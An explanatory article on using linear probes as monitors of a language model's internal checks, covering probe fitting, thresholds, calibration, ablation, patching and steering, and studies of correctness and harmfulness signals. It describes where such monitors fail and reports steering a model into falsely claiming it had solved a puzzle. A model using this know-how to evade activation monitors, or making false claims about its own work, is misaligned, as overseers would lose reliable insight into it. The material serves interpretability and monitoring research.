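# Probes for tracking a language model's self-checks and auditing the model after upgrades

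## What a probe reads and what counts as an internal check

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a neural network's internal activations. In a language model, the property can be almost anything for which researchers have labelled examples, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a statement is true, whether the model's own answer is correct, or whether a user is asking for something dangerous. Training the probe on these examples doesn't change the model. Since the model has to compute its activations anyway, a probe adds very little computation, which makes probes attractive as monitors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind the probes that Google runs on its Gemini models to detect people seeking help with cyberattacks.

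Some probes look for internal checks, meaning computations in which a model evaluates its own answer or the safety of a request. A language model has no dedicated layer for these checks, and the signals researchers have found so far are spread across many layers and several positions in the text. Anyone who wants to monitor a check therefore has to search for it first, and may have to search again after a model upgrade.

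*Probing Classifiers*, a critical review by Belinkov (2021), traces the method to two groups who in 2015 trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings, the fixed vectors that stand for words. The name comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which studied image classifiers and compared its probes to thermometers that take the temperature at many places at once. In ResNet-50, a well-known image network, the probes' error rate fell at nearly every step, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the deepest layer probed. Researchers then used probes to study many linguistic properties. By the time of Belinkov's review, they were also questioning what a good score should be compared with, whether the probe had merely memorised its training data, and whether the network uses what the probe finds.

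### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), revises the vectors in a long stack of layers, and converts the final vector at the current position into a probability for every token that could come next. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, set out the arithmetic. If h(ℓ) is the vector at one token after layer ℓ, then

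h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention update + feed-forward update

The attention update comes from components called attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward update comes from a small network that works on each token separately.

This running vector is the residual stream, and an activation here means its value at one layer and one token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. The stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added, and it does no processing itself. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, so different layers can use different directions without interfering with each other. Whatever one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

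A token's position can therefore hold information unrelated to the token itself. For example, attention heads can carry the results of earlier computation about an answer to the line break after it, where a probe can read them. Elhage and colleagues also point out that the residual stream has no privileged axes. Rotating the stream, together with every matrix that reads from it or adds to it, leaves the model's behavior unchanged, but a probe fitted before the rotation would then read the wrong direction.

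In two studies, the parts of the model involved in an internal check were spread over several layers. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, studied how Google's Gemma 3 27B rates its confidence in an answer. When they altered the activation at the line break right after the answer, changes in layers 21 to 25 affected the rating most. At the colon just before the rating, layers 30 to 35 mattered most. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, trained a small model on puzzles in which it must combine given numbers to reach a target. They found that 33 of its 576 attention heads attended to the target when the model had reached a correct solution, and nearly all of these were in roughly the first half of the layers. The feed-forward components associated with words such as "correct"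 and "failed" were mostly in the second half. Switching off as few as three heads disabled the check, but so did switching off other sets of heads, and Lee and colleagues describe what they found as a critical component and not the whole circuit.

### The linear probe

The most common probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant:

s = w·h + b

Here h is the activation, w the list of weights, b the constant (or bias) and s the score. The sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), turns the score into a number between 0 and 1 that can serve as a probability.

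Suppose a model's activations had only three numbers, and a probe for "this answer is right" had weights w = (1.0, 0.5, 0.8) and bias b = −1. For the activation h = (0.5, −1.0, 2.0), multiplying each number by its weight gives 0.5, −0.5 and 1.6, which add up to 1.6. Adding the bias lowers the score to 0.6, and σ(0.6) is about 0.65, so the probe gives the answer about a 65% chance of being right. If the third number in h were 1.0 instead of 2.0, the score would be −0.2 and the probability would be about 45%.

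The vector w is a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far the activation lies along it. A linear probe misses anything that a single direction cannot capture. Some researchers use a more flexible probe, such as a small neural network, but it may compute the property itself rather than find it in the model. Belinkov reports experiments in which linear probes did much better on real labels than on random ones, while non-linear probes tended to do well on both, a sign that they were memorising the labels.

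A probe reads a model's activations because they can contain information that the output doesn't show. Liang and colleagues give the example of a small model that keeps giving the same wrong answer when asked a mathematics question repeatedly. Comparing the answers would show no sign of doubt, yet the activation lies close to a direction associated with uncertainty.

### Fitting the weights and choosing a place

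There are two usual ways to find w. Logistic regression starts from labelled activations, with y = 1 for examples that have the property and y = 0 for the rest, and adjusts w and b to make the labels as probable as possible. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) writes out the quantity to minimise, the average over all examples of

−[y log σ(s) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(s))]

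plus a penalty α‖w‖² that keeps the weights small. In the three-number example the bracketed term costs 0.44 if the answer was in fact right and 1.04 if it was wrong.

A difference-of-means probe needs no optimisation. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) took the average activation for questions that a model went on to answer correctly and subtracted the average for questions it got wrong: w = μ_true − μ_false. With μ as the midpoint between the two averages, the score of a new activation h is (h − μ)·w/‖w‖, its distance from the midpoint in the direction of w. If the averages were (2, 1) and (0, 1), then w would be (2, 0), and an activation of (1.5, 3) would score 0.5. About 160 questions were enough for a robust probe, and 2,560 did as well as the full set of 48,540.

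Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, explain how the two methods can disagree. Suppose truth lies along one direction in activation space, and an unrelated feature lies along another that is not at right angles to it. Logistic regression tilts w to cancel the interference, so the probe sorts its training data well but no longer points along truth. Difference of means keeps the truth direction in this case but sorts less accurately, though correcting for the spread of the data can recover the lost accuracy. On LLaMA-2 models, Marks and Tegmark found the two methods about equally accurate, but intervening with the difference-of-means directions had more effect on the model's output. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compares both methods on medical facts phrased in different styles. The gap was small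 in every style but one, where difference of means did better on all four models. The choice of method seems to matter more for intervening on a model than for reading its activations.

Researchers must also choose which layer and token a probe reads. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, and tried every second layer in small models and every fourth in large ones. Early layers did poorly, and performance levelled off around the middle layers. They chose the layer using 10,000 questions set aside for the purpose, which is sensible because trying dozens of layers and reporting the best result on the same data overstates how good the probe is. On mathematics problems, *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) likewise found weak confidence signals in early layers and only modest differences among the later ones.

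There is less agreement about which tokens to read. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), probes at three tokens on the boundary between the user's turn and the model's reply gave nearly the same results, and on Gemma a probe on the average over the task text did visibly worse. But *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compared fitting methods and token choices and settled on logistic regression with an average over tokens. Kramár and colleagues also average over tokens in their basic linear probe, which applies w at every token of a prompt at one middle layer and takes the mean. The best choice of tokens depends on the property and the model, and researchers find it by trial.

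### Thresholds, error rates and calibration

A monitor flags every case whose score is above a chosen threshold. Suppose a probe gives three harmful requests scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four harmless ones scores of 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor flags two of the three harmful requests, a true-positive rate of 67%, and one of the four harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 25%. These two rates at the threshold in use are the monitor's operating point. Raising the threshold to 0.65 removes the false positive and still catches the same two harmful requests. Lowering it to 0.35 catches all three but keeps the false positive. Which error matters more depends on the use. Kramár and colleagues gave false positives the most weight when they set their thresholds. Harmful requests in their field look very much like ordinary defensive security work, and a monitor that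 keeps interrupting such work is of little use.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures a probe without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The seven requests make twelve pairs of one harmful and one harmless request. The harmful one scores higher in eleven of them, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all seven scores leaves it at 0.92, but the monitor would flag nothing if its threshold stayed at 0.5.

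A probe is well calibrated if, among answers to which it gives an 80% chance of being right, about 80% are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Answers are grouped by confidence, and the ECE is the average gap between each group's mean confidence and the share of its answers that were right, weighted by group size. If half the answers get 0.9 and 80% of them are right, and the other half get 0.6 and 40% are right, the gaps are 0.1 and 0.2 and the ECE is 0.15. Confidence that a model states in words can be scored in the same way. For Gemma 3 27B, Kumaran and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71, so the model's ratings were not far off on average but only moderately good at separating right answers from wrong ones.

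### Changing activations to see what happens

Training a probe uses the model only to produce activations, so a high score cannot show that the model uses the information the probe reads. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and observe the model's behaviour, which is called a causal intervention.

Ablation removes an activation or a component's output by replacing it with something uninformative. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists zeros, an average, random values, and the value from another input as the usual substitutes. The choice matters because a model that receives an activation unlike any it normally produces may break for reasons unrelated to the question being tested. Kumaran and colleagues used an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence cases. If behaviour changes after a well-chosen ablation, the model was relying on what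 the researchers removed. If behaviour stays the same, the result is harder to interpret, since a second copy of the information may exist elsewhere in the model.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines activation patching as overwriting activations in one run of a model with activations saved from a run on a different input. *PatchLens* (2026) gives an example in which the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter saves the activations from the Eiffel Tower run, then runs the Colosseum prompt again with the activation at one layer and token replaced by the saved one. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts. If the answer doesn't change, the relevant information is elsewhere.

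Marks and Tegmark did this with the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and the true statement that Toronto is in Canada, swapping one activation at a time. Swaps affected the model's verdict at the city's name, at the end of the statement, and at the point where the model was about to answer. They concluded that truth was probably represented in the activations over the statement's last word and full stop. However, swapping one activation at a time can miss effects that components produce jointly. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates how much is missed in an idealised case with simple (affine) connections between components and a class of cubic hypotheses about their effects. Patching single sites cannot detect 30.0% of the dimensions of that class when there are two sites, and 71.4% when there are five.

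Steering adds a multiple of some direction v to an activation h, giving h + c·v. The direction is often a probe's own w. In the three-number example, adding 0.5·w raises the probe's score from 0.6 to about 1.55 and its probability from 0.65 to 0.82. The score rises by arithmetic whether or not w is meaningful, so the experiment is to see how the model's behavior changes. Lee and colleagues added their probe's directions to the activations of the puzzle-solving model and could make it output a false claim that it had found a solution.

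### Two kinds of check

Judging whether an answer is right and judging whether a request is harmful are different tasks, and there is no reason to expect a single signal for both. An answer like "Paris" can be checked against an answer key, while somebody has to decide what counts as harmful, and reasonable people will disagree. A model can detect a dangerous request as soon as it has processed it, whereas checking an answer normally requires an answer, though Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues could predict success on trivia from the question alone.

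A model's judgment that a request is harmful is also distinct from the decision to refuse that usually follows. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that activations at the last token of the user's instruction clustered by whether the request was harmful, while activations at the last token of the whole prompt clustered by whether the model would refuse.

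### Present, used, intended

Three claims about an internal check are easy to confuse: that the information is present in the activations, that the model uses it, and that the model intends something by it. For example, a model may give a wrong answer while a correctness probe on its activations gives a low score.

The activations may contain information that the answer is wrong. The low score supports this if the probe works on new data and beats suitable controls. The controls are needed because probes succeed surprisingly easily. Alain and Bengio put probes on an untrained digit-recognition network, and the random layers alone reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%. Belinkov describes retraining the probe on shuffled labels as a check. If a probe reaches 90% on the real labels and 85% on the shuffled ones, most of its success is memorisation.

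A probe can also detect something that merely accompanies the property. True statements are often more probable than false ones, so a supposed truth probe might be measuring probability. Marks and Tegmark guarded against this by including negated statements about cities, such as "The city of Paris is not in France". Among these, the true statements tended to be less probable, with a correlation of −0.63 between truth and the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text.

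Information counts as present here if a simple classifier can extract it at that point in the model. Later layers make information about an image easier to extract, but as Alain and Bengio note, they cannot contain more of it than the image itself does.

A probe's success does not show that the model uses the information, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. Belinkov cites one group who used a probe for grammatical number to change a language model's activations, which improved its performance on sentences that test subject-verb agreement. Another group erased properties such as part of speech from the activations and found that a high probe score for a property did not necessarily mean a large loss in performance when it was erased. In the confidence experiments of Kumaran and colleagues, probes could read whether the answer was correct even at positions where steering had no effect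 on the model's reported confidence, so the rating did not seem to depend on the information at those positions.

Saying that the model gave the wrong answer on purpose is a much stronger claim. The model might have registered the error, and the signal might even have made its wording more cautious, but it still answered wrongly because training had rewarded it for always giving some answer. Neither a probe score nor a successful intervention on the correctness signal can rule out this explanation.

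The field's vocabulary can mislead readers. Zhao and colleagues measure a model's "belief" that a request is harmful by checking which of two clusters an activation is closer to. Their steering experiments give some reason to think that the model also uses this signal. But a reader who concludes from the word "belief" that a model knowingly helped with something harmful is inferring intent, which the measurement does not show.

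## Where models register that an answer is right or wrong

Researchers have found signals about an answer's correctness in a model's activations before the model starts to answer, while it reasons, and after it has finished. Before there is an answer, a probe can at most detect how likely the model is to get the question right. Once there is one, the activations can also hold information about that particular answer, and a probe can learn to predict whether the answer is right or whether the model will call it right if asked. Models often call their own wrong answers right, so a probe that predicts the model's verdict well can still predict correctness poorly.

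### Before the answer

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues built a difference-of-means probe that reads the last token of the question. They fitted it to TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, for six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On new trivia questions, it predicted whether the model would answer correctly with an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.83. Without retraining, the same probe scored 0.73 to 0.88 on which country a city is in, 0.68 to 0.83 on the birth years of notable people, and 0.78 to 0.86 on simple sums such as 5 plus 2. It scored 0.50 to 0.60 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems that take several steps.

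Some of this signal reflects the difficulty of the question, which one can estimate without looking inside the model. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a classifier only on embeddings of the question text from a separate model. On trivia it beat the probe for five of the six models. But it did worse when the subject changed, scoring 0.58 to 0.72 on birth years, where the probe did better for every model. The activations therefore seem to contain something more general than the typical wording of a hard trivia question. The probe also usually beat the models' stated confidence, although on simple sums Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence scored 0.91 against the probe's 0.84.

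The individual scores seem to largely reflect the model's familiarity with the person. Among the birth years that Mistral 7B got right, those of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein had the highest scores. When models replied "I don't know", which the prompt did not invite, the replies mostly scored at the very bottom, below ordinary wrong answers. But one of the highest-scoring wrong answers was for A. A. Milne, whose birth year Mistral gave as 1892 instead of 1882. A signal that tracks familiarity would miss this kind of mistake, because Milne is famous and the model got only the date wrong.

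When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues fitted a separate direction to each dataset, each direction did reasonably well on new questions from its own dataset, so the failure on GSM8K doesn't mean that the activations contain nothing about mathematics. But most of the directions from the smaller datasets were nearly perpendicular to each other, so a probe that works on facts may be reading the wrong direction for mathematics.

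### While the model reasons

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They often reach an answer, express doubt about it, try another approach, and reach the same answer or a different one. A probe can classify each of these intermediate answers as right or wrong. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this on six open reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*.

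The researchers first split each chain of thought into paragraphs and searched for words such as "wait", "alternatively" and "double-check", which tend to mark a new approach. They grouped paragraphs that followed the same approach into chunks. Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, extracted the answer each chunk reached, if any, and compared it with the answer key. The researchers merged chunks without an answer into the nearest chunk that had one. For one of the models, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 1,000 problems from the MATH competition dataset produced 6,259 labelled chunks averaging about 615 tokens.

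The probe reads the last layer's activation at the last token of a chunk and outputs p, the probability that the chunk's answer is right. Since 77% of the MATH chunks were right, a probe could reach a low error by always predicting "right". Zhang and colleagues therefore changed the weights in the usual loss, which for one chunk becomes

−[wα·y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Here y is the label as before, w is the ratio of wrong to right answers in the training data, and α is a tuned factor. If 80% of the answers are right, w is 0.25, so with α = 1 each right answer counts a quarter as much as each wrong one. The search covered both linear probes and small neural networks, and favoured the smallest of the ten best. It chose a linear probe in 15 of 24 combinations of model and dataset.

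For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH, 0.80 on AIME (a harder mathematics contest) and 0.67 on KnowLogic, a set of multiple-choice logic puzzles. According to the paper's text, every AUROC is above 0.7 and the expected calibration error is below 0.1. The KnowLogic score is an exception to the first claim, and the tables include calibration errors as high as 0.14, for the smallest model on AIME. Most calibration errors are much lower, and the lowest is 0.01. On AIME, a larger model reached an AUROC above 0.9, though the test had only 25 problems.

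A well-calibrated probe can still be a poor classifier. For QwQ-32B on GSM8K, the calibration error was 0.03 and the accuracy 83%, but the macro F1, which gives the right and wrong classes equal weight, was only 0.49. The probe labelled 99% of the right answers as right, but at the threshold used it labelled almost everything as right, so it would have been nearly useless for catching errors.

Zhang and colleagues also tested each probe on the other datasets. These are the AUROCs for R1-Distill-Llama-8B:

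| Training data | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The probe trained on GSM8K does little better than guessing on logic puzzles. Even a probe trained on the puzzles themselves only gets 0.67, so part of the problem is a weak signal there. The logic probe ranks mathematics answers fairly well, but its probabilities are badly off, with a calibration error of 0.31 on AIME. A threshold chosen on one subject can therefore fail on another even when the ranking carries over. The paper's similar tables for other models repeat the same in-subject scores for every model, so the gains and losses they list are unreliable.

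#### Predicting and stopping early

The signal is present before the end of a chunk. Zhang and colleagues trained a probe on activations from the ends of paragraphs within each chunk to predict whether the upcoming answer would be right. Its accuracy was 79% at the end of the chunk, and was lower by 14 percentage points a tenth of the way through, 10 points halfway through, and 5 points at 95%. Most of the improvement came in the first and last tenths.

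These accuracies are less impressive than they look, because always predicting "right" would also do well on such data. Also, every chunk except the first follows an earlier intermediate answer, and a model that is double-checking often gets the same answer again. A probe near the start of a chunk might therefore be detecting whether the previous answer was right instead of predicting whether the next one will be.

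The system can also use the same probe to decide when to stop. If the first three intermediate answers score 0.55, 0.80 and 0.91 and the threshold is 0.85, the system stops at the third and returns it as the final answer. On MATH, R1-Distill-Llama-8B was right 88.6% of the time with no early stopping. A threshold of 0.85 cut the number of tokens by about 24% and left accuracy at 88.2%, while a threshold of 0.9 cut tokens by 19% with no loss of accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers gave an accuracy of about 82.5%, compared with 87.4% using the probe for a similar number of tokens.

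This experiment, on one model and one dataset, shows that the model often kept going after reaching a right answer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models encode whether an answer is correct but fail to use that information. That may be true, but the probe learned from an answer key, so its success doesn't show that the model itself could have extracted the same information.

#### Judging single steps

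One bad step can make an answer wrong, so it helps to catch it before more reasoning builds on it. In *ReProbe*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to judge every step. In ordinary chain-of-thought mode, the models wrote each step on its own line. In thinking mode, where the format is harder to control, each sentence counted as a step. The probe is a small transformer with fewer than 10 million parameters. It takes the activations from all layers at each token of the step, processes them together, averages the result over the step and outputs the probability that the step is correct.

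For training, Ni and colleagues had the models solve 10,800 mathematics problems three times each. A judge model then labelled every step. In one version the judge was DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, and in the other it was the model that had written the solution. Both versions led to similar results. Ni and colleagues call the second version self-supervised, but the judge was still given the reference answer, so the labels did not rely only on the model's own judgement.

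They used the area under the precision-recall curve to compare the probe with process reward models, which are separate language models trained to grade reasoning from its text. Precision is the share of flagged steps that are wrong, recall is the share of wrong steps that are flagged, and the area summarises the trade-off between them over all thresholds. With this measure, unlike with AUROC, the score for random guessing depends on how common errors are. Here it averaged 0.278.

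On Qwen3-8B, the best probe averaged 0.604, compared with 0.565 for the best process reward model, which has 7 billion parameters. The probe's advantage came from planning problems and general questions, even though it was trained only on mathematics. On mathematics, the reward model was slightly ahead, at 0.514 to 0.498. On Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, the reward model led overall, 0.613 to 0.585, mainly because of its much higher score on GSM8K (0.930 to 0.535). Combining the two scores worked better than using either alone on three mathematics datasets, so the activations and the text seem to contain partly different information about errors.

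Picking the best of several solutions is a harder test of a probe's usefulness. Qwen3-8B averaged 59.8% with a single solution and would have reached 72.1% with a perfect choice among five or ten. Choosing with the best probe gave 62.8%, about a quarter of the possible gain, while the best reward models gave 61.5%. Ni and colleagues note that each new model needs its own probe, because a probe depends on one model's activations, whereas a reward model can grade text from any source.

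#### What else could explain the early signals

A probe that predicts failure early in the reasoning may only be recognising hard questions. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tested this on Ouro-RLTT, a small model that runs its layers four times for each token. The probe read the first 48 tokens of reasoning on logic problems, using only attempts that had not yet stated an answer. It predicted success with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probabilities. But on a second set of 1,164 questions, token probabilities combined with simple facts about the question did about as well as the probe.

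Comparing a right and a wrong attempt at the same question controls for the question's difficulty. Kirin's probe scored the right attempt higher in 74% of 73 such pairs, so its signal did not reflect only difficulty. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison on mathematics problems. In three of four standard models, wrong attempts had clearly higher error scores than right attempts at the same problem, by 0.55 to 0.69 standard deviations. The difference was only 0.13 in the fourth. In a reasoning model, right attempts had the higher error scores, but with just 14 suitable problems that result could be chance.

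Yuan and colleagues also argue that this signal is present inside models but hidden from their text. On Qwen2.5-3B, a probe on the first reasoning step predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.79, while a classifier based on word frequencies in the same step got 0.59. But word frequencies are a crude measure of a mathematical argument. Kirin fine-tuned a language model to predict success from the same tokens the probe read, and it did about as well as the probe, so at least in that case, much of the information was in the text.

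Kirin also found a problem with an older version of the test, which read everything before the model's final-answer line. In an audit, 56% of the usable attempts had already stated the correct conclusion by then. A probe at that point could be checking an answer instead of predicting one, so any claim that a signal comes "before" the answer needs care.

#### Wrong answers with the right answer inside

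Two studies suggest how a model's activations could reveal a particular error. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, a 2025 workshop paper, studied three-digit addition. Simple probes could read both the sum the model was about to give and the true sum from its activations, even when the two differed. Error detectors built on this finding predicted with more than 90% accuracy whether the model was right. The detectors also worked on arithmetic in GSM8K solutions, where prompting the model again on the flagged steps improved its accuracy.

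*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) looked only at cases where a model had picked the wrong value out of about 50 candidates. A linear probe on the last layer still identified the correct value 74% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing. When the activations contain both the correct answer and the chosen one, as they did here, an error is in principle detectable as a mismatch between the two. But if a trivia question asks for a fact the model never learned, such as Milne's birth year, the activations may contain no correct answer to compare with.

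### After the answer

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens just after a model gives a short factual answer, when there is no reasoning to go back over. It continues the work on stated confidence described earlier, in which the line break after the answer held a signal that influenced Gemma 3 27B's confidence rating.

Neuroscientists who study decisions distinguish between first-order and second-order accounts of confidence. In a first-order account, the same signal determines both the answer and the confidence in it. For a language model, this signal is the probability of the answer's tokens. If the model always picks the most probable token, the signal can be weak, but it can't favour a different choice. In a second-order account, confidence comes from a partly separate evaluation of the finished answer, which can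 disagree with the choice. Human memory has a similar difference between recall and recognition. Someone trying to recall a name may say the wrong one and immediately recognise that it is wrong.

#### Verify, then correct

In the first stage of the experiment, Gemma answered 7,227 trivia questions and rated its confidence in each answer. In the second, a new prompt gave it the question, its answer and a line break, then asked whether the answer was correct, allowing only "Y" or "N". In the third, the model received its verdict and answered the question again. Kumaran and colleagues took the activations from the line break in the second stage, when the model had processed the question and the answer but not the request to verify.

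Gemma's first answers were right 75.5% of the time and its second answers 79.2%. In between, it endorsed 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. A standard measure of how well it told them apart is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of right answers endorsed, F is the share of wrong answers endorsed, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal distribution. A model that endorsed right and wrong answers equally often would have a d′ of 0. Gemma's was 1.67, so it did detect errors, but with a strong tendency to say yes.

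This tendency depended on the kind of wrong answer. In a separate test with 1,929 questions, the prompt attributed the answers to an unnamed candidate. Gemma endorsed 59% of its own wrong answers, 31% of plausible wrong answers from another model, 11% of clearly wrong ones, and 2% of answers unrelated to the question. Gemma seems to have the most trouble catching its own mistakes, presumably because it finds those answers plausible.

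Gemma's stated confidence supported the second-order account. It predicted which wrong answers Gemma would reject with an AUROC of 0.74, while the token probabilities did no better than chance, at 0.48. But the token probabilities were slightly better at predicting whether the first answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.76 against 0.74 for stated confidence.

#### What the layer-30 probe predicts

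A linear probe on the line break at layer 30 predicted the verdict with an AUROC of 0.986. Kumaran and colleagues compared it with a combination of token probabilities, stated confidence and whether the answer was right, which reached 0.908. The gap was much larger among wrong answers, where the probe reached 0.958 and the combination 0.715. A classifier using the words and lengths of the question and answer reached only 0.564. These results suggest that the model's activations already largely determine its reply by the time it reads the request to verify.

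The figure of 0.986 measures how well the probe predicts whether the model will output "Y" or "N", not how well it detects errors. Gemma output "N" for only about 540 of its 1,764 wrong answers, so a monitor that predicted its verdicts perfectly and flagged every expected "N" would catch about 31% of the errors. The probe's score had a correlation of 0.91 with the strength of the verdict but only 0.46 with whether the answer was right.

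Gemma's activations only weakly indicate which of its own errors it can fix. Gemma changed 856 of its wrong answers, and about a third of the new answers were right. The probe predicted which ones were right with an AUROC of 0.614, while the behavioural signals did no better than chance, at 0.475. The probe's AUROC rose to between 0.81 and 0.86 in the test with wrong answers that were not the model's own. In that test, however, the model had often answered the question correctly on its first try, so the probe may have been detecting whether the model knew the answer.

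The main findings held for a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, with AUROCs of 0.961 for the verdict and 0.679 for successful corrections. They also held on MNLI, a task in which the model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. As with mathematics and logic, verdict probes transferred much better in one direction between trivia and MNLI. A probe that Kumaran and colleagues trained on MNLI scored 0.934 on trivia, but one trained on trivia scored only 0.587 on MNLI.

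#### Restoring and removing the signal

To test whether the model uses the signal at the line break, Kumaran and colleagues first replaced the answer's token vectors with averages, removing the information that identified the answer being checked. On the 1,000 questions in this test, d′ fell from 1.17 to 0.09. They then restored the original activation at a single token and layer. Restoring the line break at layer 30 raised d′ to 0.89, recovering 74% of the loss. Restoring the answer's last token at layer 15 recovered all of it, as did restoring the prompt's last token at layer 35. This order suggests that the information moves from the answer to the line break, and then to the prompt's last token, where the model gives its verdict.

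A probe could decode the verdict at the token right after the line break, but restoring that token had no effect at any layer, so the model did not seem to rely on that copy of the verdict.

Removing the line break's activation by replacing it with an average had almost no effect on d′ at any layer. Doing the same to the last token of the answer badly disrupted error detection in the early and middle layers, but by layer 27 d′ had recovered to 0.82. Removing both at layer 27 lowered it to 0.31. The line break was therefore sufficient to restore most of the model's error detection but not necessary for it, probably because the answer token holds much of the same information.

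These tests are stronger evidence than the probe alone that the model uses something at the line break, but they don't show exactly what it is. The restored activation might contain a finished evaluation, as Kumaran and colleagues propose. It might also contain a copy of the answer that later layers evaluate. A probe can already read the verdict there, which suggests that the activation is at least partly an evaluation.

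### Why some probes could not foresee wrong answers

In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) report that their probes were close to random at predicting whether Llama 3.1 8B's multiple-choice answer would be wrong, which seems to contradict much of the above. They trained linear probes on the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The probes could often predict which option the model would choose after a chain of thought, and similar probes could predict refusals and failures to follow a required format. Over 27 datasets, using the probe's prediction when its confidence was high and letting the model reason otherwise reduced computation by 65% on average, with an accuracy loss of at most 1.4%.

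They suggest that a linear probe can only use knowledge that the activations already contain, so it can't detect an error if nothing in them indicates that the answer is wrong. This is consistent with probes missing confident mistakes, but it can't be the whole explanation. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B before it had answered, and got an AUROC of 0.80 on trivia. Since the model was the same, the difference must come from the questions or the set-up.

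Lucky guesses are one possible explanation for the near-random results, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues avoided multiple-choice questions because of them. Suppose a model always answers half of a set of four-option questions correctly and guesses on the rest, and a probe perfectly separates the two groups. A quarter of the guesses will be right, so lucky guesses make up 20% of the right answers. The other 80% all score above the wrong answers, while the lucky guesses tie with the wrong answers and count as half. The AUROC is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. If the model could answer only a tenth of the questions without guessing, the AUROC would still be about 0.65. So guessing weakens the signal, but it could explain near-random results only if the model guessed nearly all the time.

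The chain of thought may matter more. The trivia answers were short and immediate, so the model's state at the end of the question largely determined the outcome. In Ashok and May's set-up, the model first wrote an explanation, which could introduce an error or correct one. Their probes for the model's choice also did slightly worse when the output was longer. Familiarity with the subject seems to drive much of the trivia result, but it may be less informative for multiple-choice questions, which list the right answer among the options. The model can recognise an answer it could not have recalled, or choose a plausible wrong option on a subject it knows well.

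The timing also differs from that of studies that read activations during or after an answer. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, tested multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity and read the activations at the letter of the chosen option. They built a strong baseline from everything available outside the model, including the question, the options, the chosen letter, token probabilities and agreement between repeated samples. Adding the activations raised the AUROC by 0.029 for Qwen2.5-7B and by 0.060 for Llama-3.1-8B. The activations therefore contain some information about whether a multiple-choice answer is wrong, at least once the model has chosen, but the signal is modest, in line with the 0.67 that Zhang and colleagues found on multiple-choice logic puzzles.

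Kumaran and colleagues' high scores don't conflict with Ashok and May's result, because those scores are for predicting the model's verdict. The verdict is a fact about the model, like which option it will choose or whether it will refuse. Whether the answer is right also depends on the world, and a model with a mistaken belief can choose the wrong option and endorse it with no sign of the error in its activations. It is unclear how much of the remaining gap comes from the multiple-choice format and how much from the chain of thought. Separating the two would require giving the same model the same questions in both formats, with and without reasoning, which none of these studies did.

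## Testing whether a readable check affects behaviour

An accurate probe doesn't show that a check is running, because a model's activations can contain information that its later computation never uses.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, distinguishes between the causal interventions described earlier by what they test. Removing information that a probe can read, the method of *Amnesic Probing* (2020), tests whether that information matters to the model's behaviour, while patching tests whether it is enough to produce that behaviour.

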